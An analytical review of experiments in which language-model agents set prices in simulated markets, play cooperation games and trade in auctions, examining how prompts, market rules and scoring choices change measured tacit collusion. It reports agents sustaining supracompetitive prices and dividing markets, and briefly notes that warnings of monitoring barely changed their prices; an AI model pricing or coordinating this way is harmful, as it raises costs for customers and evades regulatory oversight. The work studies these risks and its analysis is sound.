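# Sensitivity of multi-agent AI risk measurements to prompts, environment parameters and communication design

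## What do these studies measure, and what do their designers choose?

Multi-agent risk experiments put several artificial agents into a simulated market or game and record whether they collude, cooperate or exploit one another. In most recent work, each agent is a large language model. A researcher gives it a goal, then shows it the state of the market and asks for a decision in each of tens or hundreds of rounds. The outcome can depend heavily on the set-up. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Google's Gemini 3 Flash compete as sellers. Prices averaged almost the monopoly level in one version of the experiment, but only a seventh of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level in another. The researchers used the same model and simulated customers in both versions but changed how the agents saw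 past trading and how they submitted their prices.

People outside the laboratory read such results as evidence of risk. Competition law targets agreements between people, and high prices that arise without an agreement may escape it. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, quote a senior US Justice Department official who warned of "fully automated cartels operating without any human involvement". They also cite early deployments at Delta Airlines, which has announced that generative AI sets part of its domestic fares, and in Project Vend, where the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop. Safety researchers want to find such behaviour before deployment, and the position paper *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) calls for certifying agents before they make market decisions.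 A certifier who tested Gemini 3 Flash in only one of the two versions above would have reached a conclusion that results from the other version contradict.

### The pricing duopoly

Much of the pricing work uses one small market. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello used it in 2020 to study Q-learning, an older kind of algorithm that learns prices by trial and error, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, adapted it to language models. Two firms sell similar but not identical products. In each period both name a price at the same moment, and each customer then buys from firm 1, buys from firm 2, or buys nothing. The share of customers who choose firm 1 follows a formula that economists call logit demand:

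share₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

The 2 is the quality of each product. The 0.25 sets how sensitive customers are to price (a smaller number would make them switch more sharply). The lone 1 represents the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs the firm 1 to supply.

Two prices in this market serve as benchmarks. The first is the competitive or Nash price, about 1.47, at which neither firm gains in a single period by changing its price alone. A firm that raises its price earns more on each sale but loses some customers, and these effects balance when its margin, p − 1, equals 0.25/(1 − s), where s is the firm's share. At the Nash price, both firms satisfy this condition. The second is the monopoly price, about 1.93, which a single owner of both firms would charge. That owner would lose nothing when customers moved from one firm to the other, so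 the condition becomes p − 1 = 0.25/(1 − 2s).

Each firm earns about 22.3 per 100 potential customers when both charge the competitive price, and 33.7 when both charge the monopoly price. Both would therefore like the high price, but neither can trust the other to keep it, because a firm that drops to 1.47 while its rival stays at 1.93 earns 36.8 and leaves the rival with 11.8. Firms can still keep prices high without an agreement if each expects a price cut to bring retaliation. Economists call this tacit collusion.

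In Fish and colleagues' study, the agents play for 300 periods. Each agent sees its own sales and profits and both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, but never the demand formula. Because a language model keeps nothing between calls, each agent also writes itself a note of plans and insights, which the software pastes into its next prompt. The agents cannot send messages to each other, and they are not told in the prompt that the competitor is a machine.

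Bichler and colleagues add a harsher variant in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer. Cost is 0.10, and no customer pays more than 0.36. On their grid of 21 prices, a seller can take the whole market from a rival at the same price by cutting its own price by one step, 0.013.

### Scoring a market

Researchers usually report a collusion index, which puts the outcome on a scale from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly or cartel). In its price form it is

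(observed price − competitive price) / (monopoly price − competitive price).

An average price of 1.70 in the standard duopoly therefore gives (1.70 − 1.47) / (1.93 − 1.47) = 0.5. The profit form uses profits instead of prices and can give a different value. When both firms charge 1.70, each earns about 30.4, so the profit index is (30.4 − 22.3) / (33.7 − 22.3) = 0.71. It is higher because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and flattens out near the monopoly price. A reader who compares a price index from one paper with a profit index from another can find a difference even if prices were the same in both.

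Both forms can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, in this market before any training in pricing. The model charged so much that it lost most of its customers and earned far less than a competitive firm would, giving a price index of 13.1 and a profit index of −1.69.

The zero point of the index can also shift. In the winner-takes-all market, Bichler and colleagues set zero at the cost of production. The index there can reach 0.10 even when two firms price at an equilibrium, because prices move in fixed steps and cutting by the smallest step is sometimes not worthwhile. In their headline results, Keppo and colleagues report the percentage by which prices exceed the competitive level rather than an index, for example 22 percent for two patient agents. In the standard duopoly, the monopoly price is 31 percent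 above the competitive price, so a 22 percent increase would give an index of about 0.7. The same increase would give a lower index in a market with a higher monopoly price.

Designers also choose which periods of play to score. Fish and colleagues average the last 50 of their 300 periods, while Tran and Yu score the second half of each session.

The word "collusion" in the index's name implies more than the index measures. Fish and colleagues deliberately define algorithmic collusion broadly, as any supracompetitive outcome (a price or profit above the competitive level) that learning algorithms produce without a human having designed them to. Bichler and colleagues avoid the term because of its legal meaning. Tran and Yu object that an index measures the position of an outcome but not whether any agent would punish a price cut.

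### Cooperation games and auctions

The other common test bed is the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but two defectors each score less than two cooperators. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, have agents play this game for ten rounds. Their main score is the cooperation rate, the share of rounds in which an agent cooperates.

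The pricing duopoly has the same structure. If each firm can charge only 1.93 or 1.47, the profits rank in the same order as the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs. A firm earns 36.8 if it alone charges the lower price, 33.7 if both charge the higher price, 22.3 if both charge the lower price and 11.8 if it alone charges the higher price. Researchers treat cooperation between the players as success in cooperation studies but as harm in pricing studies, where it raises prices for customers, who are not players in the game.

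In both, it matters whether the game is repeated and how it ends. If players know that round ten is the last, the standard argument is that they have no reason to cooperate in it. Cooperation in round nine then can't be rewarded, so they have no reason to cooperate there either, and so on back to the first round. This argument doesn't apply when the end is uncertain. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever, and let d be the probability of another round. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − d) points and an immediate defection 5 + d/(1 − d), so cooperation earns at least as much whenever d is at least one half. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tell their agents that play will very probably continue, typically with a probability of 99 percent, and cap play at 500 rounds. By this reasoning, mutual cooperation is stable in a game like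 theirs but not in one announced to last ten rounds, though a language model may not reason this way.

Several other games recur. In a public goods game, each player decides whether to pay into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. Everyone gains if all pay, but each player does better individually by not paying. In a shared-resource game, players harvest from a stock, such as fish in a lake, that collapses if they take too much and otherwise regrows. When a game has more than two possible moves, its designers must also decide what counts as cooperating. In the Traveler's Dilemma, where two players each file a claim and the player with the lower claim has the advantage, Liu and colleagues treat the highest claim as the cooperative one.

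In a continuous double auction, buyers and sellers post bids and asks over many rounds, and a trade happens whenever a bid meets an ask. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, use five buyers who value each lot of metal at $100 and five sellers who value it at $80, over 30 rounds. Each agent can trade one lot per round at the midpoint of the matched bid and ask, so a bid of $94 and an ask of $92 give a price of $93. They take $90, halfway between the two values, as the competitive price. This benchmark is less firm than the one in the duopoly because, with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would let all ten agents trade. They also have a second language model read each seller's reasoning and grade it for coordination from 1 to 4, which gives a score for intent as well as price.

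### What the designer decides

Before running any of these games, designers must choose many details that the payoffs don't specify. A configuration is a complete set of these choices. The main choices, with examples, are below.

| Choice | Examples |
|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 in the main experiment of Fish and colleagues; seven open-weight models in Liu and colleagues |
| Goal text | Maximise long-run profit (Fish and colleagues); minimise the average market price (one prompt in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*) |
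| Persona | A "strategic participant" who looks for patterns to exploit (Ye and colleagues) |
| Visible history | The last 100 periods (Fish and colleagues); the last 30 (Tran and Yu); anything from 0 to 80 rounds (Liu and colleagues) |
| Notes | Plans and insights, rewritten each period (Fish and colleagues); a growing memory store plus a scratchpad (Agrawal and colleagues) |
| Output format | A single price, or a probability for each of 21 prices (Bichler and colleagues) |
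| Messaging | None (Fish and colleagues); one message per round to all other sellers, on or off (Agrawal and colleagues) |
| Number of agents | Two to five sellers (Keppo and colleagues) |
| Horizon | Ten announced rounds (Ye and colleagues); an uncertain end (Liu and colleagues) |
| Units | All money multiplied by 1, 3.2 or 10 (Fish and colleagues); by 20 in the winner-takes-all market (Bichler and colleagues) |

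Some design choices are easy to overlook, such as how to handle unreadable answers and how to set opening conditions. Ye and colleagues record a defection if their software still cannot read an agent's answer after one retry, while Bichler and colleagues, in their point-price set-up, keep the agent's previous price. A model that often garbles its replies would therefore look hostile in the first experiment and steady in the second. Agrawal and colleagues noticed that the first bids and asks could steer a whole session, so they generate these at random, between $80 and $85 for buyers and between $95 and $100 for sellers.

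Ten design choices with two options each make 1,024 combinations, and each combination needs several runs because language models answer with some randomness. Bichler and colleagues call testing every combination (a full factorial design) infeasible. They ran 13 configurations, five times each, to separate the ingredients of their two set-ups. Most studies test few of the possible combinations, usually by changing one thing at a time from a starting point that somebody else chose.

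### Two kinds of change

Ye and colleagues distinguish two kinds of configuration change. A representation change alters how the agent receives the same information, such as whether a persona is written as prose or a list, a history as a table or a story, or prices in units of one or ten. A design change alters the simulated system itself, such as the number of firms, who can talk to whom, or how much the agents remember.

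A change in a score should be read differently depending on whether the design or only its representation changed. Economists have long expected prices to fall as firms enter a market, so an index that drops with a fourth or fifth seller may reflect competition among the agents, and the drop can show the limits within which a finding holds. No economic theory predicts that a player will cooperate less when its persona is written as a bulleted list instead of a paragraph, yet in experiments by Ye and colleagues, such a rewrite cut GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by 75 percentage points. Sensitivity of this kind raises the suspicion that the wording produced the finding.

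The line between them is less clear than the definitions suggest. Ye and colleagues list memory length as a design choice, but their examples of representation changes include showing the last three turns instead of the full history, which also removes information. Changes to the goal text can fall into either category. Replacing "maximise profit" with "minimise the market price" gives the agent a different task, whereas rewording the profit goal may or may not, depending on how a model interprets it. Researchers also often change both at once. The low-price Gemini set-up described at the outset replaced the period-by-period record with a summary, which mostly changes the presentation, though it loses the order of events. It also changed the market by hiding the rival's price and letting the agents revise their prices only once every 50 periods.

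A score that stays the same under every change can still lack construct validity or external validity. Construct validity is whether a score measures the concept it is named after. In the standard duopoly, an agent that always charged twice its cost would set a price of 2.00 and get a price index of 1.17, under any prompt and with any history. It would be wrong to call this stable score "collusion", because the agent would never take its rival into account. External validity is whether a finding holds for other models, other settings and real deployments. The sellers in these experiments have one product, unlimited stock and customers whose tastes never change. Bichler and colleagues note that real pricing systems must handle inventory, product ranges and differences among consumers, all of which their markets leave out.

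## How far does the wording of the instructions move measured collusion?

Fish and colleagues wrote two versions of the instructions for their pricing agents and kept everything else the same. Both versions open with the same paragraph, which describes the job as helping a user set a price and makes long-run profit the "TOP PRIORITY". Both then ask the agent to explore many pricing strategies, and differ only after that.

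The first version, P1, repeats that profit is the goal and adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, P2, invites "possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes". It also reminds the agent that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, and asks it to settle on a strategy only when confident that it earns the most. Neither version mentions collusion, retaliation or price wars.

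The researchers ran 21 sessions with each version, using GPT-4 for both firms. Prices and profits were above the competitive level under both versions. Prices were much higher under P1, in some sessions above the monopoly price, and the two firms' joint profit came close to the monopoly maximum. If the wording made no difference, a price gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 100,000 repetitions of the experiment, and a profit gap as large as the one observed less than once in 20.

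One might suspect that P2 simply teaches the agent something useful, namely that lower prices sell more. Fish and colleagues checked this by putting the question to P1 agents, which consistently answered that a lower price does sell more. The wording seems instead to change what the agents concentrate on. In the plans they write for themselves, P1 agents say more about sustaining prices and reacting to the competitor, and P2 agents more about undercutting and exploring. (Planting such sentences in an agent's notes also moved its prices.)

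### Sign and size

In the experiment, GPT-4 agents price above the competitive level under either text, but how far above depends on the text. Keppo and colleagues cite the study as showing that language models collude "robustly across prompt variations", while according to its abstract, seemingly innocuous phrases substantially influence the degree of supracompetitive pricing. Both descriptions are fair, but the claim of robustness rests on two texts and mainly on one model.

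With another model, the choice of prompt also affected whether prices tended to end above or below the competitive price. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) kept the same prompts, market, memory and number of sessions, but replaced GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model that had priced sensibly in a trial without a rival. P1 again produced clearly higher prices and profits than P2. Of the 21 sessions with each prompt, 16 ended above the competitive price with P1 but only 6 did with P2, and the average P2 price was below the competitive price.

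In the seven sessions per prompt that used the original price scale, prices averaged 1.73 under P1 and 1.40 under P2, or 0.57 and −0.17 on the price index. A researcher who had tried only P1 would have reported that DeepSeek-V3.1 tends towards collusion, and one who had tried only P2 that it competes harder than theory predicts.

The gap of 0.74 is large compared with the effects of changing the agents' incentives. When Keppo and colleagues made one of two patient agents care only about immediate profit, the index fell by about 0.40. They used a different model, so the comparison is rough.

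It is less clear that the difference between P1 and P2 is innocuous. A lawyer would probably find nothing to object to in either text, but as an experimental treatment, the change alters several things at once. P1 discourages any move that costs money, which would include a price cut that might start a price war. P2 permits costly experiments, mentions undercutting, and tells the agent to delay its commitment. An agent still experimenting in the last 50 periods, when the researchers take their measurements, may score differently from one that has settled, even if both would end up at the same price. Comparing two whole paragraphs can't show which phrase is responsible. That would take further versions, such as one with only the reminder about undercutting and another with only the permission to experiment.

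### Telling agents not to collude

Published results conflict on how an explicit instruction not to collude affects prices, though it might be expected to move them further than a few lines about exploration do.

Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, to avoid tacit collusion, without saying how. With this instruction, the average price that two patient agents settled on fell from 2.31 to 1.04, well below the competitive price of 1.47 and barely above the production cost of 1.

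*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* reports a very different result for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model trained to reason before answering. When the instruction kept long-run profit as the top priority but called it "imperative" to avoid both intentional and tacit collusion, the average price rose from 1.67 to 1.90. It rose further, to 2.07, when the researchers added a Wikipedia description of how cartels work.

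A second test, which is in the paper's appendix but not in the slides, resolves much of the conflict. The researchers gave the same instructions to GPT-5.4, a much more capable model. Its average price fell from 1.55 to 1.47, almost exactly the competitive price, and its profit index fell from 0.20 to zero. Adding the cartel description or a warning about penalties made no further difference.

| Model | Sessions | Prices shown before play | Average price without the instruction | Average price with it |
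|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 20 | Within 0.05 of 1.47 | 1.67 | 1.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20 | Within 0.05 of 1.47 | 1.55 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | None | 2.31 | 1.04 |

The first two rows share the same market, wording and starting prices, so the difference between them must come from the model. The small model is also bad at turning other goals into prices. When asked to maximise demand, which calls for the lowest possible price, it charged 1.84, more than when asked to maximise profit. When asked to minimise the market price, it charged 1.32, still well above cost. The paper attributes this to extra instructions making the small model reason less well, which seems right.

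The gap between prices and profits also weakens the paper's claim that collusion persists when agents are told to avoid it. If both firms had charged a steady 1.90, each would have earned about 33.7 per 100 customers, close to the monopoly profit. They earned 24.4 on average, not far above the competitive 22.3. The agents must therefore have charged very uneven prices, whether across periods or sessions or between the two firms. Customers paid more but the firms gained little, which looks more like confusion than like a cartel. The choice of index matters here as well, because the profit index fell from 0.44 to 0.19, and anyone looking only at profits would have concluded that the instruction worked.

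GPT-5-mini's response was also only a partial success, because the agents followed the new instruction largely by giving up the original goal of making a profit. An agent that stopped colluding but still pursued profit would charge 1.47. These agents charged 1.04, at which each firm earns about 2 per 100 customers, a tenth of the competitive profit. Before the instruction, they charged 2.31, which is far above the monopoly price, and two firms that both charge it earn only about 24 each. The "57 percent above competitive" that Keppo and colleagues report for these agents before the instruction therefore brought them little extra profit.

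Starting prices may partly explain why GPT-5-mini dropped to cost while GPT-5.4 stopped at the competitive price. *Collusion Risks* adds an invented first round to each agent's records, with prices close to 1.47, so an agent told not to collude can comply by staying there. Keppo and colleagues gave their agents no such reference point, so cost was the only low price they were shown. But GPT-5-mini also priced at 1.05 without any ban on collusion when both agents were told to value only immediate profit, for which the right price is again 1.47. It may simply price near cost whenever nothing in the prompt emphasises the long run.

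One result fits neither explanation well. When one of the two agents could not see its rival's past prices, the ban brought the pair down only to 1.44. If GPT-5-mini were treating cost as the proper competitive price, this pair should also have dropped to about 1.04. A downward spiral in which each agent undercuts the last price it saw fits better, because an agent can't undercut a price it can't see. With five sessions per condition, this is only a guess. Running GPT-5-mini with the invented first round, and GPT-5.4 without it, would show how much the starting prices contribute.

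Warnings about monitoring had weaker effects than bans. When the small DeepSeek model was told that the government was monitoring its behaviour, its average price fell from 1.67 to 1.62. The price was 1.72 when it was told that its thoughts were monitored instead, and 1.57 when it was told that both were. All of these differences could be due to chance. Garra added two sentences to the prompt, saying that an antitrust regulator was watching and that sustained high prices might bring penalties. The P1 price fell from 1.73 to 1.58, but the P2 price rose slightly, from 1.40 to 1.45.

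Garra concludes that the warning reduced sensitivity to the prompt, because the gap between P1 and P2 was no longer statistically significant. The gap shrank from 0.33 to 0.13, but with seven sessions per prompt, a real difference of 0.13 could easily go undetected. Six of the seven P1 sessions still ended above the competitive price.

Even if an instruction works in the laboratory, it may be of little use to a regulator. Keppo and colleagues point out that firms have little reason to add a line that lowers their profits, and that an authority could hardly verify that they had done so. Still, the GPT-5.4 result shows that language models do not set high prices in this market regardless of the prompt.

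### When software writes the prompt

People wrote all the instructions discussed so far, but developers increasingly let a language model revise an agent's prompt based on the agent's results. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested how this affects pricing.

Two GPT-5.2 agents competed in four simulated markets, each lasting 30 periods. Their prompt had a fixed part, which asked them to maximise profit and explore widely, and an open part for strategic advice, which started empty. After each round, a reviewing model read each agent's records from each market in turn and rewrote the advice. Both agents then received the same new text. Tian ran three such rounds. The reviewer had to keep its advice general, without mentioning particular prices, and Tian explicitly prohibited it from using the text to pass secrets between the agents.

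By the third round, the advice to each agent was to think about its price relative to the competitor's, raise it when the competitor's prices drifted upwards, avoid charging exactly the same price, and stop experimenting after a couple of weak results, but none of the advice proposed an agreement.

Total profit did not change significantly over the three rounds, but prices varied less, the two agents shared profit more evenly, and each agent's profit came closer to what it would earn under a monopoly. Only this last change was statistically significant (p = 0.03). The evidence is modest, because Tian also tested total profit, and a standard correction for even two tests would double the p-value to 0.06. The agents behaved similarly in four new markets with different demand, so the advice was not specific to the markets where the reviewer developed it.

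Tian calls the result stable tacit collusion. The behaviour did become steadier, but the advice could produce that without any collusion. An agent told to stop experimenting early will have steadier prices whether or not it expects a rival to punish a price cut. The mechanisms that Tian identifies in the advice are steady discounts relative to the competitor, the avoidance of ties, and shared knowledge of the prices at which demand drops sharply. They do not include retaliation. The advice to follow a competitor's prices upwards most resembles coordination, but the final text also includes advice to be somewhat cheaper than the market leader, which sounds more like competition.

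The set-up also made coordination easier. A single reviewer saw both firms' private records, aimed to raise their combined profit, and wrote the same instructions for both. Rival firms might be in that position if they bought their pricing agents from the same supplier, but not if each optimised its own prompt. Repeating the experiment with a separate reviewer working for each firm would show whether optimisation still leads to the same result.

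Whatever one calls the outcome, the experiment shows a practical difficulty in testing agents before deployment. Three rounds of automatic revision filled an empty space in the prompt with pages of strategy that no human wrote. Anyone who tested only the original prompt would learn little about the agent eventually in use.

### A new wording or a new task?

Banning collusion or ordering agents to minimise the market price changes their task, so the score should change too. The small DeepSeek model's failure to respond sensibly is a limitation of that model. Sensitivity to wording is clearly a measurement problem only when two sets of instructions give the same goal and the same information, because the difference in wording should not then affect the score.

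Few of the pricing comparisons meet that standard. P1 and P2 share a goal but give different advice on how to pursue it, and Tian's reviewer adds a whole strategy.

*Collusion Risks* includes a test that seems closer, which replaced business terms with letters but kept the numbers the same. Price became X, profit became Y, and the agent had to choose X to maximize Y in the long run. The small DeepSeek model's average price rose from 1.67 to 2.83, just short of the stated maximum of 2.89, and its profit fell far below the competitive level.

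But removing the words also removed information. A reader who sees "price" and "quantity sold" knows that the second tends to fall when the first rises, but can't know this about X and Z. When the researchers added a description of how the variables affect one another, the price fell to about 2.4. They also ran the test with a single seller, for whom the best price is about 1.80. It charged 2.14 with the ordinary words and 2.79 with the letters. Since the letters raised the price even when there was nobody to collude with, the rise in the two-firm market can't be taken as a rise in collusion.

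Changing the currency unit is a cleaner test, because multiplying all the money in the market by 3.2 or by 10 changes neither the goal nor the economics. Garra did this for both P1 and P2, converted the prices back, and found no significant difference between the scales under either prompt. With only seven sessions for each combination, a moderate effect could have gone undetected, although the effect of the paragraph of advice was clear in the same data.

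The strongest evidence that wording alone can change a score therefore comes from experiments outside pricing, in which Ye and colleagues changed only the format of a persona and cooperation collapsed. It is still unknown how much the index for the pricing duopoly would vary across, say, twenty paraphrases of P1 that a careful editor would consider equivalent.

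## How far do the rules of the market or game decide the result?

Economic theory predicts how prices will change when sellers care less about the future or know less about each other. If agents keep prices high because they expect retaliation, prices should fall when retaliation becomes less likely or less costly. Keppo and colleagues based their experiments on this reasoning.

### When retaliation deters a price cut

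They start from the grim trigger, a textbook strategy of cooperating until the other player defects. In a pricing game, both sellers hold a high price until one undercuts the other, and then both charge the competitive price forever. Suppose a seller earns C per period while both hold the high price, D in the one period when it alone undercuts, and N per period at the competitive price. The discount factor δ is the weight the seller puts on next period's profit relative to this period's, so a seller with δ = 0 cares only about this period's profit.

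Holding the high price for ever is worth C + δC + δ²C + …, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). Undercutting is worth D + δN/(1 − δ). The first is at least as large as the second when

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

In the standard duopoly, the high price is 1.93 and the low price is 1.47. A seller earns 33.7 per period when both hold the high price (C), 22.3 when both charge the low one (N), and 36.8 when it alone undercuts (D). The threshold for δ is therefore 3.1/14.5, or 0.21. For a seller with δ = 0.95, holding is worth 674 and undercutting about 460. Because the model allows only these two prices, it makes collusion look a little easier to sustain than it would otherwise be. A seller free to pick any price would undercut to about 1.66 and earn 41, which would raise the threshold to 0.40.

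Retaliation also requires the rival to notice. If it detects a price cut with probability m, the condition becomes

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − C + m(C − N)).

With the two-price figures, the threshold for δ is 0.35 when the rival notices half of all price cuts and 0.73 when it notices a tenth. A seller with δ = 0.95 would gain by cutting its price only if the rival noticed fewer than about 1.5 percent of cuts. Both sellers must meet the threshold, so one impatient seller is enough to end collusion.

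### Patience and data access

Keppo and colleagues tested these predictions in the standard market with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model. They ran each condition ten times. A run stopped once all sellers' prices had stayed within 5 percent of each other for 100 consecutive rounds, or at round 1,000.

Two patient agents (δ = 0.95) settled at an average price of 1.80, 22 percent above the competitive price. When one of the two was impatient (δ = 0), the average was 1.62, or 10 percent above. When both were patient but one could not see its rival's past prices, the average was 1.58, or 7 percent above. Two impatient agents charged 1.47, exactly the competitive price.

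The effects go in the predicted directions but differ in size from the predictions. With one impatient seller, the grim-trigger condition fails at every price above 1.47, so the pair should have ended at 1.47. The shape of the profit function may explain why their prices did not fall that far. In one run that the paper describes in detail, the patient agent charged about 1.65 and the impatient one about 1.60. The best reply to 1.65 is roughly 1.55, but it earns only 1 percent more than 1.60 does, so an agent that learns from its own sales records would find little reason to go lower.

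The unequal-data result fits the theory even less well. Demand in this market has no random element, so a seller whose sales drop at an unchanged price should easily be able to infer that its rival has cut its price, even without seeing that price. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe, though, the sellers never established a high price. The agent without data picked 1.60 in round 2, noting that it had no information to guide its choice, and stayed there. Its rival briefly tried 1.65 and then settled at 1.55, close to the best reply to a rival that never changes its price. Average prices differed very little across the ten runs, so the other runs were probably similar. Prices were low because the agent without data guessed low and stopped reacting, not because cheating went undetected.

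Patience is also a prompt instruction in these experiments. The researchers vary the discount factor stated in the prompt, but the simulated market itself does not discount future profit. They defend this as realistic because a firm would configure its agent the same way, which seems fair. But it means that the effect of patience depends on how a model interprets the number, just as the effect of P1 depends on how it interprets the advice. GPT-5-mini, for example, priced near cost when told to value only immediate profit.

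In the same model, differences between agents lowered prices but moved profits closer to those of a successful cartel, which complicates the claim that such differences weaken collusion. The average price fell from 2.31 to 2.00 with one impatient agent and to 2.09 with unequal data. Keppo and colleagues count this as confirmation of the claim, but 2.31 is so far above the monopoly price that the fall raised profits. If both firms charged the average price, each would earn about 33 per 100 customers with one impatient agent and 32 with unequal data, compared with 24 without these differences.

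### More sellers

With three patient agents, the average price rose to 2.00, which Keppo and colleagues report as 36 percent above the competitive level. The average price was 11 percent above that level with four agents and 3 percent above it with five.

They measure all of these against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The same demand formula gives a lower competitive price when there are more sellers, and a higher monopoly price, because each new seller also adds a product that some customers prefer. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, uses this market with four firms and lists benchmarks of 1.33 and 2.05. Recalculating for each group size changes the picture:

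| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Rise over 1.47 | Rise over own competitive price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 22% | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 36% | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 11% | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 3% | 15% | 0.26 |

Five agents were therefore not pricing competitively. Their average price was even higher than the reported figure, because the five-seller runs never met the stopping rule, and for such runs the researchers report the lowest price that any agent charged in the final round.

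The rise at three sellers is harder to explain. The average varied by only about 0.02 between runs, so the rise isn't noise. The higher monopoly price accounts for part of it, but the index also rises, to 1. If a seller can undercut to any price, the patience (δ) needed to hold the monopoly price increases from 0.40 with two sellers to 0.49 with three, 0.56 with four and 0.62 with five. The agents' δ of 0.95 is above all four thresholds, so simple theory permits full collusion in every market and predicts neither the peak at three sellers nor the fall after it.

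The three agents may have found the monopoly price, or they may have settled on 2.00 because it is a round number and twice the cost. The monopoly price in this market is exactly 2.00, so the result fits both explanations. Raising the product's quality from 2 to 2.1 would move the monopoly price away from 2.00 and show whether the agents follow it or stay at the round number.

Keppo and colleagues also found that agreement took longer in larger groups, averaging 195 rounds with two sellers and 542 with four. Some of this delay comes from the stopping rule, which compares one pair of prices with two sellers and ten pairs with five.

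### Different models in one market

Firms that buy pricing software from different suppliers will not all run the same model. When Keppo and colleagues paired their 32-billion-parameter agent with a 14-billion-parameter version, prices were almost unchanged at 21 percent above the competitive level, although the pair took more than twice as long to settle. When they paired the language model with a Q-learning algorithm instead, prices ended only 2 percent above the competitive level if the algorithm's strategy was fixed and 8 percent above if it kept learning. These figures are again for the lowest final prices. The researchers suggest that governments could encourage firms to use different kinds of algorithm.

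Lee's experiment gives reason to doubt that a mix of models generally protects customers. Lee ran eleven combinations of the cheapest models from four suppliers, 20 times each. In each run, four firms competed for 200 periods under a shortened version of P1, the prompt that Fish and colleagues wrote. When all four firms used the same model, the profit index averaged 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's index was negative because its prices drifted up to an average of 2.62, far above the monopoly level, and drove customers away, not because the firms competed fiercely.

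The index was 0.31 across all mixed markets and 0.40 across single-model markets, a difference that chance could easily produce. It varied more with the particular mixture. Two Gemini and two Claude firms reached 0.92, higher than either model on its own. Two Claude and two DeepSeek firms reached 0.33, and a market with one firm of each kind reached only 0.02. The results for individual mixtures are uncertain, because after a correction for the number of comparisons, only the four-way mixture differs significantly from its single-model counterparts, and only on one of two tests.

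Lee traces the pattern to opening prices. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Both lowered their prices for about 30 periods and then almost stopped adjusting, so markets with Gemini in them tended to settle at a higher price. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price settled at 3.00, where each firm earned less than half the competitive profit.

After the freeze, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini firms lowered their own price in the next period only 22 percent of the time, and Claude firms 18 percent. DeepSeek firms took advantage of this in markets they shared with Gemini, charging 1.79 to Gemini's 1.85 and making more profit. Under a grim trigger strategy, such an undercut would have ended the high prices. They lasted, which suggests that inertia sustained them more than fear of punishment did.

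Lee also ran each combination in two batches on consecutive days. For the mixture of Gemini and GPT, the index was 0.05 on the first day and 0.65 on the second, although no setting had changed. The other ten combinations were more stable, but for this combination, ten runs on a single day would have been badly misleading.

### Dividing the market

Firms can also collude by dividing the market between them. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had two agents, each acting as a firm, choose how much of the same two products to supply, instead of choosing prices. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total amount of it that both firms supply. In the main set-up, one firm can make the first product for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse.

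In the original experiments, with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, firms soon specialised. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that the cheaper producer of each product took over its market in all ten runs of the main set-up, and that firms often settled near 80 units of one product and 5 of the other.

Competition alone would produce some specialisation. At the competitive equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and both products sell for 63.3. If the firms instead divide the market by making 80 and 5, the price falls to 57.5, so customers pay less than they would under competition. Each firm still earns almost exactly the competitive profit. A real cartel would supply 60 units of each product at a price of 70.

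A later version of the study by Lin and colleagues, with six newer models, also measures how much customers benefit. In one GPT-4.1 run, the firms split the products completely, and customers got only 73 percent of the benefit they would have had under competition, which is close to the cartel outcome. Many of the models divided the markets, but only a few restricted output enough to hurt customers. The most telling case is a run with costs of 49 and 50, where the agents specialised even though competition would have given a nearly even split.

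Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with three newer models, alone and in mixed pairs, to test whether rules could prevent market division. They ran 90 sessions with no rules, 90 with a written ban in the prompt, and 90 with a published system of penalties. In the penalty sessions, a program monitored output and issued warnings, then fines of 35 to 100 percent of a round's profit, and finally suspensions. To deter collusion, the chance of a penalty times its size should be at least as large as the gain from colluding. This reasoning resembles the grim-trigger condition, except that an outside authority does the punishing.

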